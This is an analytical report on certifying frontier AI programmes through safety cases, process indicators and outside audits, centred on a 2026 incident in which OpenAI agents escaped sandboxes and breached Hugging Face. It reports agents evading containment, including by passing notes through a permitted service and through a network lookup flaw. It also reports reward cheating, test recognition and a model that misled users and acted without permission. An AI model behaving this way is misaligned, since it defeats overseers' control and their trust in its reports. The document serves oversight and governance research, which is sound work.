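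In that account, dated 20 July, the company wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access. On the same day, its staff linked suspicious activity on the company's network to the break-in at Hugging Face. Both can be true because the company's statement covered only one model in one kind of internal use. A certificate for a whole programme would need a safety case for every setting in which agents run.

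### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run. 卜's summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, extends this to starting a run as well. The difference matters to a certifier because a run could begin without a safety case under OpenAI's narrower wording.

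The guidelines call for evidence on alignment (whether training produces a model that acts as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. For alignment, the company would check training tasks for flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating, since those rewards teach it to cheat more. It would also track whether the model recognises tests, and set limits beyond which the run cannot proceed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out its real plans, which would undermine the assumption behind the monitoring claim in the worked example.

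For containment, OpenAI recommends repeatedly using saved versions of the model in training to try to break the sandboxes and the systems that host them. It also recommends keeping tamper-proof records of agents' activity.

After the team writes its case, another team member writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and assessing the risk independently. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run answer for the case in their performance reviews, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

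During the run, a monitor should catch most known kinds of misconduct, and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time. The company should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if it learns of something that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. After a serious incident, OpenAI would look for the cause in the training process, notify any affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publish its findings once the investigation ended.

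Before the Hugging Face attack, the automatic pause might have done nothing on 27 June, because staff responded to that day's alert. The plan for an invalidated safety case would have applied a month earlier, but only if the team that noticed agents on the internet had known that a safety case depended on the agents staying offline.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express notes that they leave out internal and external deployment, which make up most of what a company does with a model once it works. They give auditors enough access to verify a case, but the company's own executives hold the veto. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, identifies another gap. He would count any misconduct a model attempts or intends as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. His rule would matter in the worked example, where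 the estimate starts from 100 attempts a year. A company that recorded only successful escapes could not check that number, and might take a year without escapes as proof of good conduct when its sandboxes had simply stopped the attempts.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because, it says, new behaviour appears at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification, know how its parts behave, and can work through the ways it might fail. Developers of a large model instead train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. They often have no settled right answer to test it against, so they compare it with people or older systems that nobody certified.

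OpenAI describes its guidelines as part of what a safety case should contain, and says it is putting them into practice. A certifier would have to decide whether to accept a partial safety case. Under a strict burden of proof, a company could not continue a run whose documentation falls short of a full one. A certifier that accepted partial cases temporarily would need to specify which parts a company could leave unfinished and what limits on the run would compensate.

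### Reviews from research to release

Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company handles the stages that the September guidelines leave out. A model begins in research, where it trains and works in sandboxes. It may then move to internal deployment and finally to external release. OpenAI says it evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next.

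OpenAI relies on different protections as a model advances. In research, it does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to escape the sandbox. It has also built a central control that it says can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. Once a model reaches internal deployment, employees can let it use the internet and the company's messaging system, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment, on controls built into the surrounding systems, and on live monitoring.

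In the worked example, this move would deliberately weaken the containment claim and rely on the conduct claim to compensate. Yet much of the evidence on conduct comes from when the model was confined. A model that behaved well in a sandbox may have had no opportunity to do otherwise, or may have recognised that it was being tested. Reviewers at this stage therefore have to ask why good conduct in confinement should carry over to a setting where the model can reach far more. One answer is that nobody knows yet, and that a small group of employees will use the model under close monitoring until there is better evidence. OpenAI did roughly this with its long-running model.

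The reviews have stopped at least one release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model sometimes misled users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without permission. According to Mowshowitz's post, OpenAI still hopes to train future models from the same base. Holding back the release did not settle whether that training would be safe, so the company would need a separate safety case for it.

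Outsiders must rely on the company's own account of how demanding the reviews are. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A certifier would want both the review and the oversight to be mandatory for any decision that gives a model wider access. Apollo Research's pilot is a first attempt at a partial outside check. It examines four claims about whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their controls.

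### Updating a case as the system changes

Lee and colleagues, most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, propose a reusable outline of a safety argument for systems that developers keep updating and redeploying. In this "continuous-evolution pattern", the developer keeps numbered versions of its claims, compares each new system with the previous one, and links measurements called safety performance indicators to particular claims.

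In the example, version 1.0 of the case covers agents with a code editor and offline packages. When the company adds the search tool, it starts version 1.1 and marks each claim as unchanged, revised or unsupported. It labels each piece of evidence with the version of the model and tools it came from, so a reviewer can see that the break-out tests belong to version 1.0. Before the change takes effect, the company runs the old and new set-ups on the same tasks and looks for differences, such as more attempts to reach forbidden services.

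Comparing each version only with its predecessor can miss risk that builds up over frequent updates. If the company accepts any update that raises its estimate of risk by no more than 5%, the estimate could be about 2.7 times the original after 20 updates, even though each increase looks harmless. The company should therefore also compare every version with the fixed ceiling.

An indicator gives warning between versions. The monitoring claim, for example, might depend on the monitor catching at least 95% of planted misconduct. If the figure falls to 90%, the claim loses its support and somebody has to re-examine it, even if nobody has announced a change. The main limitation of indicators in a safety case is that each one covers a failure somebody had already imagined. At OpenAI in May, a count of blocked internet connections could have stayed low while agents were exchanging notes through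 a service they were allowed to use.

Lee and colleagues propose that software update the safety case automatically with each round of design or testing. That would save much work and make it harder to lose track of evidence. But it could also add new results to an old argument without anyone checking whether the argument still holds. For instance, after the company adds the search tool, the software could file new test scores under the containment claim even if the reasoning behind that claim no longer held. Software can reasonably update the evidence, but a person should have to sign off the argument.

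They also envisage a registry of approved versions and an outside validator to check that a case is complete and its evidence genuine. The registry would especially help a certifier because a company could not rewrite a claim after an incident to make it look as though the case had never covered the failure.

A programme's safety cases also depend on one another, because companies use models to generate training data for other models and to grade their work. Under the September guidelines, staff should be able to trace all these uses of a misaligned model so that they can undo its influence. If a grading model turns out to reward deception, the safety case for every run it graded is in doubt. In a programme-wide set of safety cases, each would need to list the others it relies on.

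The evidence that this approach works for frontier AI is thin. Lee and colleagues demonstrate their method on a government system for evaluating tenders, which changes far more slowly than a model in training and has much less opportunity to evade its operators.

### Safety across the system's whole life

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think most work on AI safety cases reflects a misunderstanding of the method, which comes from their field. Safety engineers start the case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. The AI literature is mostly about whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues say that in such a case, the developer calls the model safe because it tested the model and found nothing wrong. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe to fly rests on choices engineers made throughout its design,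 and tests such as firing birds at it only add to that argument.

For AI, those earlier choices include what to leave out of the training data, such as material that could help someone build a weapon, and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. A reviewer who first sees the model just before release cannot influence either choice.

The analogy is limited because engineers can explain from physics why a thicker blade survives a bird, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory of how a training choice will affect a model's behaviour. AI safety cases will therefore have to rely more on tests. But the effects of some early choices are clear without a theory. For example, a company that never gave its agents a route to the internet has a stronger containment claim than one that gave them a route and tested the filters.

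OpenAI's guidelines, published about six months after the critique, address part of it by covering the training process itself. The company still splits its assessment of a model by stage, with documents for reinforcement learning and reviews at later stages. Feakins and colleagues object to a similar proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at others. Separate documents are probably unavoidable when different teams do the work, but someone has to be responsible for the claims that span them. In the worked example, the decision to let graders see the model's reasoning is made during training, and the resulting failure of the monitor might appear only months later in internal use.

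They also argue that a safe organisation matters more when a model is more capable and opaque. This contradicts a suggestion they find in an earlier paper on AI safety cases, that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter mainly for weak systems. OpenAI's failure to connect the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack supports their view.

### Whether a finished case lets testing stop

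Bowen and colleagues have a different worry about safety cases. Feakins and colleagues quote them as reading British defence standards from 1997 to require only that evaluators confirm "a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop", and reply that this misrepresents the method. The British Ministry of Defence has extensive guidance on managing equipment throughout its life, and engineers keep re-evaluating military systems until they are retired.

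The reply is convincing about the doctrine, but it does not remove the incentive. A team that needs a case to continue a run has good reason to test until its claims have enough support, and much less reason to keep testing afterwards. Safety engineers know this problem from experience. They call cases that sit unread after approval "shelf-ware", and use "paper safety" for cases that serve only to rubber-stamp a decision.

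A certifier could counter the incentive by making continued testing part of the case. In the example, the containment claim might be that staff or models have tried to break out within the past two weeks, using the current version of the model and its tools. If the testing stops, the claim becomes false and can no longer support the top claim. This requirement would not ensure that the testers try hard, so the certifier would also need to see what they attempted and what they found.

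### What a reviewer can do about bias and hidden assumptions

Whoever writes a safety case is trying to reach a particular conclusion, and this affects which evidence they include. Feakins and colleagues discuss the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's claim that the format has bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that a good case should be a record of evidence about risk gathered throughout development. But a certifier cannot decide anything from evidence without an argument, and if the company did not put its reasoning in writing, somebody would have to supply the reasoning in private. It is therefore better to keep the written argument and make it harder to slant.

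*Safety Cases* recommended in 2024 that reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. The International AI Safety Report later repeated the advice. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. That history is a reason for caution about the format, but it does not show that an opposing argument is useless when an author has a stake in the outcome. OpenAI's dissent is a small version of the same idea. It would be more useful to a certifier if the certifier chose who wrote it, because a colleague on the same team may have to work for years with the people they criticise.

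A reviewer can also make it harder for the company to select only favourable evidence after the tests. Before testing begins, the company would write down which results would count against each claim. Afterwards, it would hand over all the results, including those from tests it abandoned. Tests do not support a claim if no possible result would have led the company to withdraw it.

Reviewers need another method to find unstated assumptions. Before reading the company's case, the reviewer can list ways the run could cause harm, then look for each one in the tree. Writing the list first is important because missing branches are hard to think of after studying a well-drawn diagram. The reviewer can then take each step in the argument, suppose that the evidence is accurate but the claim is false, and ask how that could have happened. For the agents' sandboxes at OpenAI, this exercise might have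 led a reviewer to ask whether agents could pass messages through a shared service.

These checks will not catch every faulty assumption. Mowshowitz worries that the guidelines rely on listing the remaining risks, and a long list can look complete when it is not. The reviewer can at least track how often surprises occur. After OpenAI's repairs in early July, agents were back on the internet within about a day of the evaluations resuming. On 20 September a model in training got out again through a flaw in how the network looked up internet addresses, and the company halted work on its most capable models for 11 days. Each repair may have been sound, but a company that keeps discovering new ways out has evidence that its list of them is incomplete. A reviewer should weigh that evidence against the containment claim even when every known hole is closed.

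## Measuring whether safety processes work

Much of a safety case depends on routine work, such as reading alerts, fixing weaknesses and stopping runs. A process indicator is a repeatable measurement of how well that work is done, such as how long a person takes to respond to an alert. Between reviews, a certifier could use these indicators to check whether a company still does what it described to get its certificate.

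Assessors need different evidence to show that a safety process exists, that staff follow it, and that it reduces harm. Suppose a company requires staff to review serious alerts within 30 minutes. The policy document shows that the rule exists, and time-stamped records can show that staff follow it. Neither shows that the reviews prevent harm, because staff could review every alert on time and still let a dangerous run continue. OpenAI's on-call staff did much the same on 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. To test whether the reviews reduce harm, the company could stage an attack without warning the reviewers and see whether they stop it in time.

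Indicators also differ in timing. Leading indicators, such as the share of planted misconduct that a monitor catches, are available before any harm occurs. Lagging indicators, such as the number of break-ins last year, count failures after they happen. Near misses fall in between, because a safeguard has failed but luck or another safeguard has prevented the harm. A certifier concerned with catastrophes cannot wait for lagging indicators, but it also cannot fully check that its leading indicators predict catastrophes, because there have been none to compare them with.

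A clean record can be especially misleading. In March 2026, AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reported that OpenAI's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions over about five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, with none at the highest level. The attack on Hugging Face came four months later. The March count may well have been accurate, because OpenAI's monitors did not cover the cybersecurity evaluations where the attack began.

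### Ten indicators and how each can mislead

| Indicator | Unit | Source of data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of model activity monitored | Percentage of sessions | Monitoring logs, checked against a list of every running job | The company leaves a whole type of work out of the total |
| Time to detect | Minutes from the first forbidden action to an alert | Drills, replays and real incidents | Misconduct that nobody detects has no detection time, so the average omits the worst cases |
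| Time to human response | Minutes from the alert to the start of a review | Paging records | Someone acknowledges the alert without investigating it |
| Time to stop a run | Minutes from the alert to the model's last action | System logs | The company starts the clock at the order to stop, which hides the time staff took to decide |
| Serious incidents and near misses | Number per quarter, by severity | Incident reports | Poor monitoring or a narrow definition lowers the count |
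| Overdue fixes | Number past their deadline, and days late | Repair tickets | Staff extend deadlines or close tickets early |
| Exceptions granted at release reviews | Share of reviews that waive a requirement | Minutes of the reviews | The company loosens the requirement, so nobody needs an exception |
| Results of unannounced drills | Share of drills in which staff prevent the simulated harm | Records kept by the organisers | Word gets out, or the organisers choose easy scenarios |
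| Staff willingness to report concerns | Share who say they would report one | Anonymous survey run by outsiders | Staff who fear exposure give the safe answer |
| Safety staffing | Alerts per qualified person on duty | Rotas and alert logs | The rota includes people who lack the time or authority to act |

Some of these units are hard to define. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents in the July incident also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs and an account at another, unnamed service. A company could count this as one incident, because one set of evaluations led to all of it, or as at least three, because it had at least three outside victims. The count means little if the company can choose between these methods after the event.

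Safety staffing should be measured relative to workload. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once. They said the evaluations move so fast and produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. A safety team could therefore double in size and still have less time for each alert than before.

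### OpenAI's detection and stopping times

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published its own measurements of three of these indicators: time to detect, time to human response and time to stop.

| Measurement | Figure | Clock starts when | Clock stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection in a replay of the July incident | About 30 minutes | Agents first leave the sandbox in the recording | The monitors alert the security team |
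| Detection in September | Within 15 minutes | A model in training reaches the internet | The monitors raise an alert |
| Human response in September | 3 minutes | The monitors raise the alert | Someone starts to review it |
| Stopping the September run | About 2.5 hours | The monitors raise the alert | Staff shut the run down by hand |
| Stopping a research job in November | At most 35 seconds | The control system receives an order to stop | The job can get no more output from a model |

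OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitors, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes this would have given staff time to intervene before the models could reach outside services. The result is good evidence that the monitors now cover where the July incident began and can recognise what happened there. It is much weaker evidence that staff would have stopped the agents, because a replay doesn't test how staff respond to an alert.

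September's figures come from a real escape, so they cover people as well as software. Detection and the first human response were quick, but the process then failed. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI admitting that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which led to confusion over whether it should have stopped. The run continued for more than two hours after the first 18 minutes. If OpenAI had published only the times for detection and first response, readers would have thought that staff had the escape under control within those 18 minutes.

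OpenAI already had a rule for such cases. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, describes the process. When monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Assuming that the September escape counted as such a violation, the run went on for about two hours past the deadline. The first steps of the process worked, but the pause, which would have limited the harm, did not happen on time. In late October the company was still working on a safeguard to pause activity automatically when nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

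The 35-second figure describes Control Room, the central stop control that OpenAI announced on 9 November. Researchers have to register each job with it, and the software that runs the models checks with it before producing output. This addresses a real weakness, because it does not rely on each experiment's code to carry out a stop command. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that Control Room also refuses all requests if its own service fails. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring system has decided to stop the job. OpenAI's account of the September incident does not separate the time staff spent deciding from the time spent shutting the run down. If staff spent nearly all of that time deciding, a faster switch would have saved very little of it.

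CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that when Control Room stops a job, the underlying research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program that an agent had already launched might therefore continue. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and has not said how often it has used the system to end jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

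The three-minute response also applies to only part of the company's work. OpenAI says false alarms make it impractical to page people at all hours about every kind of activity. Only alerts about frontier training can page staff at night. Alerts about most other activity page staff only during working hours, and those about internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, page nobody. With a 40-hour working week, about three-quarters of the time falls outside working hours. A certifier would need the rate of false alarms and separate response times for each kind of work, including nights and weekends, because a figure from a training run would not apply to the whole programme.

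### Why a replay is weaker than a blind test

In a replay, the people who prepared the monitors already know what they need to detect. Any reasonable response to the July incident would have made a repeat easier to detect. Missing it would have been alarming, but detecting it is little evidence that the monitors would catch an attack that works differently.

Recordings of unmonitored agents also can't show how agents would respond to new monitors. They might behave differently or write less about their plans. This limitation matters more as models improve, because OpenAI says its advanced models have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals.

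September's escape was better evidence in one respect, because the model found a route to the internet that OpenAI had not prepared for. But the public knows the detection time only because the monitors caught the escape. If they had missed two similar escapes that month, the 15-minute figure would be the same. Real incidents therefore show how quickly a company detects misconduct when it does detect it, but they don't show how much it misses.

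A blind test can measure how much misconduct a company's monitoring catches and how quickly staff respond. An outside team designs misconduct that the monitoring staff have not seen and plants it in ordinary work, with harmless targets, at times that only a few people know. The team records which attempts set off an alert, when someone responded, and when the last action took place. Because the team knows how many attempts it made, it can calculate the share that went unnoticed. But planted misconduct may be easier to spot than real misconduct, and staff who recognise a drill may respond faster than usual.

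OpenAI tests its monitors with simulated attacks, invented transcripts and recorded incidents, but its October account gives no detection rates. The company also gives closer review to a random 5% of the activity that its first filter does not flag, which can provide useful data on missed cases. If reviewers found three serious cases in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that the filter had missed about 60 in total. Publishing such an estimate would help outsiders more than publishing another detection time, although it would leave out any cases that the closer review also missed.

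### Checking the share of activity monitored

Monitoring coverage may be hard to report accurately, even though a company can count what its monitors review. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 99.9% coverage for its monitoring of internal coding agents. METR and Redwood Research then tested the monitoring for three weeks from 21 July and found that about 10% of the Codex activity OpenAI meant to monitor might have gone unreviewed between May and July.

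The two figures cover different months, so the first may have been accurate when OpenAI published it. It may also have been calculated correctly but from the wrong total, if the count left out the sessions that the monitors missed. To avoid this, an assessor should take the total from a separate source, such as the records of the computers that run the models.

The outside test had its own weaknesses. It was a pilot, OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential from the published summary, and the testers examined the system as it stood before the autumn expansion. METR first announced that OpenAI had repaired all the vulnerabilities, then corrected its notice a week later because one repair was still under way. A certifier should have someone retest each repair before counting it as finished.

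OpenAI has since widened its coverage to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In August the company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. A company under pressure to save money could keep its reported coverage high by reclassifying some work as exempt, so the certifier would have to control the list of exemptions too.

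### The Pre-Cert pilot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has tried to assess software developers by their processes. Its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot ran from 2017 to 2022. The FDA normally reviewed each device before it reached the market, under a framework that Congress established in 1976, but this suited hardware better than software that developers update frequently. The pilot tested whether the FDA could appraise a developer once, monitor its performance, and then ask for less evidence about each product.

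FDA's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program* describes a plan with four parts. The company would undergo an "excellence appraisal". The FDA would then decide whether a given product needed a review before sale, carry out a shorter review if it did, and follow the product's performance in use. The appraisal covered product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture.

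FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes how officials appraised nine volunteer companies in person and remotely. They spoke to software and security engineers and to clinical, customer service and human resources staff, as well as managers. They examined how the companies handled risk, tested changes, supervised suppliers and responded to defects. In-person visits went into considerably more depth, but remote reviews of data were also useful.

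The officials found that some companies had more developed processes than others. Some could show that staff followed documented procedures. More advanced companies could also show measurements they collected from those procedures and used to support safety. The most advanced could give examples of improving a process or a device because of a measurement. This last test is demanding. A certifier could apply it to an AI company by asking for the three most recent decisions the company changed because of its indicators, though the answers would not prove that the changes reduced harm.

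#### What the pilot measured

The FDA gathered more than 250 indicators from the companies, a public workshop, written comments and published research. Many overlapped because companies used different words and formulas for similar things. The agency sorted them into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, device activation and use, regression testing (retesting software after a change), releases, rollbacks to an earlier version, services, and security.

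Many of the formulas were simple. One divided the number of complaints by the number of units sold. Another measured how long a company took to restore service after a failed update. A third measured success in fixing defects by subtracting the number later reopened from the number resolved, then dividing the result by the number resolved. A company that closed 100 defects and reopened 30 would score 70%. Subtracting reopened defects reduces the incentive to close a ticket before the problem is fixed. An AI company could score repairs to its sandboxes in the same way.

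The agency also tested whether appraisals could replace part of an ordinary review. In one set of tests, officials took products that the FDA had already reviewed and replaced some of the software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Either a bare statement that the company was precertified or a full report of the appraisal could work. Summaries of intermediate length worked worst because they left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. In a second set of tests, the FDA planned to compare ordinary reviews of new products with mock applications based on the Pre-Cert approach. The FDA still used the ordinary review to decide whether each product could go on sale.

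#### What it found and why it ended

The FDA concluded that indicators of whether processes were effective and sustained over time were more informative than written procedures alone. But officials did not set criteria before the early appraisals because they did not want to constrain the design too soon, so the findings were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. The agency recommended that any future scheme decide in advance what to measure, standardise the data, and use specially trained teams.

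It also found that an appraisal of a company's processes could not replace specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. These reviews were particularly valuable for novel or higher-risk devices. The FDA needed to do more work before it could identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. Frontier models are novel and high-risk, so the pilot is a reason to combine process indicators with tests of each model and its safeguards.

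Legal limits made the pilot too small to settle much. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect the same information from ten or more parties, so the FDA enrolled nine companies. It could formally use the new approach only for products on the "De Novo" route, for new types of device without an existing equivalent, and few of the companies' products qualified. Any special rules it set for those products would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot. The FDA could not make participants provide more information than existing law required. They volunteered a good deal more, but in forms that were hard to compare.

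The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, saying the approach was impractical under its current legal powers and a new system would need legislation. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, at least one expert had warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority, and felt vindicated.

The pilot failed mainly for legal reasons, so its failure is only weak evidence against appraising developers. But it also provides no evidence that appraisal works. The FDA assumed that rigorous processes lead to safe software, and neither of its two testing goals was to find out whether companies with better indicators harmed fewer patients. An AI scheme that copied the FDA's indicators would rely on the same untested assumption, with far less experience of how AI products fail.

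### Missing evidence that controls work

Reviews of frontier AI find a similar gap between stated processes and those shown to work. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) concluded that important gaps remain in the evidence on how well technical safeguards work in the real world. They blame this partly on the pace of development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect data on them systematically. Attackers also change their methods, so a safeguard that worked last year may not work now.

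One of the few reported measurements covers prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Developers' own figures show that the success rate of these attacks fell across models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers who could try ten times still succeeded about half the time. The number of attempts matters for an indicator because a company could make the same safeguard look much stronger by reporting the success rate for single attempts.

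*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what 12 developers promise in their published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

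One criterion was whether a company's framework paired two measurements. A "key risk indicator" tracks how dangerous a model or situation is, and a "key control indicator" tracks how well a safeguard works. When the first reaches a certain level, the framework should require the second to reach a matching one. For example, a company might commit to stop a training run if more than 1 in 1,000 sessions include an attempt to escape, unless its monitor catches 99% of planted escapes. Commitments this specific were rare. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development.

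The written frameworks were also weak on internal checks. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving an internal audit team, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. A framework combining the companies' best practices would have scored 75% across the governance criteria, compared with a median of 20%. The difference suggests that companies could improve quickly by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

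Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match what companies do, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A company might have excellent monitoring despite a poor framework, or ignore a detailed one. The scores are also a year old, and Anthropic has since rewritten the framework that scored highest. The scores are evidence about the paper stage of safety processes, and show how little most companies had given outsiders to check at the later stages.

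### How targets change behaviour

An indicator can become less accurate once a certificate depends on it. If the standard requires a human to respond to alerts within five minutes, staff may learn to acknowledge them at once and investigate later. The recorded response time then improves, while the real one stays the same or gets longer. This can happen without anyone lying, because managers will naturally put effort into the figures that the certifier reads and take it from work that nobody measures.

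Pairing indicators can make them harder to game. The certifier could compare response times with the share of drills in which staff prevented the harm, so that acknowledging a problem quickly without investigating it would lower the second figure. The certifier could also calculate the results from raw logs and change the drills without notice. Fixing the definitions in advance, as the FDA recommended, would prevent a company from choosing the most flattering formula after seeing its data. The definitions would have to specify when each clock starts and which work is exempt.

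Penalties can also discourage companies from making measurable promises. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own published framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to respond "as appropriate" is much harder to fine than one that promises to stop a run within ten minutes, because a missed deadline is plainly a broken promise. An outside standard that required the same measurements from every company would remove the advantage of being vague.

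### Counting incidents without punishing honesty

A company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, so its incident count can be higher even if it is safer. Suppose one company has 100 serious incidents in a year, detects 80 and reports them all. Another has 200, detects 20 and reports those. The second company is twice as dangerous, but its published count is a quarter of the first one's. If the certifier penalises companies according to these counts, it will reward poor monitoring.

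Incident counts can be used to accuse a developer, as happened when California sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its testing is a public nuisance. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026), Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". No court has ruled on these allegations.

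According to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told the attorney general's office of more than 80 occasions when agents slipped out of its control in tests. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The public has no comparable figure for OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

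Other developers could conclude that it is safer to keep no such count. But the suit does not simply punish honest reporting. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, so the company may not have volunteered the number. The state also alleges that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A rule that protected every company that reported an incident would also protect one that had caused it through negligence.

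California wants the court to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also seeks the return of money obtained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But the court could count violations differently, and the loss of profits could cost far more.

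A certifier could judge whether a company reported an incident separately from whether it was to blame. A company would not lose its certificate merely for making a prompt, complete report, though it still might because of what caused the incident. Concealing an incident would be a serious breach even if nobody was hurt. The certifier should also publish each incident count alongside the amount of activity and the share of it that was monitored, so that readers do not mistake better detection for worse conduct.

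Somebody outside the company then has to check that the reports are complete. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors partly meet this need. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will have access to flagged behaviour and records of interventions, while METR will assess monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors could compare those records with the incidents OpenAI discloses.

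Assessors could also use staged incidents to estimate how many real ones a company fails to record. Suppose they secretly stage 20 and the company logs 15, or 75%. If it also logged 60 real incidents over the same period, the true number would be about 80, provided that real incidents are as easy to notice as staged ones. They are probably harder to notice, which would make 80 an underestimate.

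## How much evidence a low failure rate requires

A company that records its incidents honestly may go months without a serious one. A certifier can calculate how much evidence of safety that record provides from the number of chances there were for something to go wrong.

### What a clean record rules out

If every training run has the same probability p of ending in a serious incident, and no run affects another, then one run is clean (ends without a serious incident) with probability 1 − p, and n runs in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)^n.

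If p is high, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at luck with a 5% chance of happening. The highest rate that remains believable is then the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

After 40 training runs without a serious incident, the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 7.2% per run. This record therefore rules out only very dangerous programmes. A programme that averages one serious incident every 20 runs would still complete 40 runs without one about 13% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a serious incident, or 750 years at 40 runs a year.

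| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

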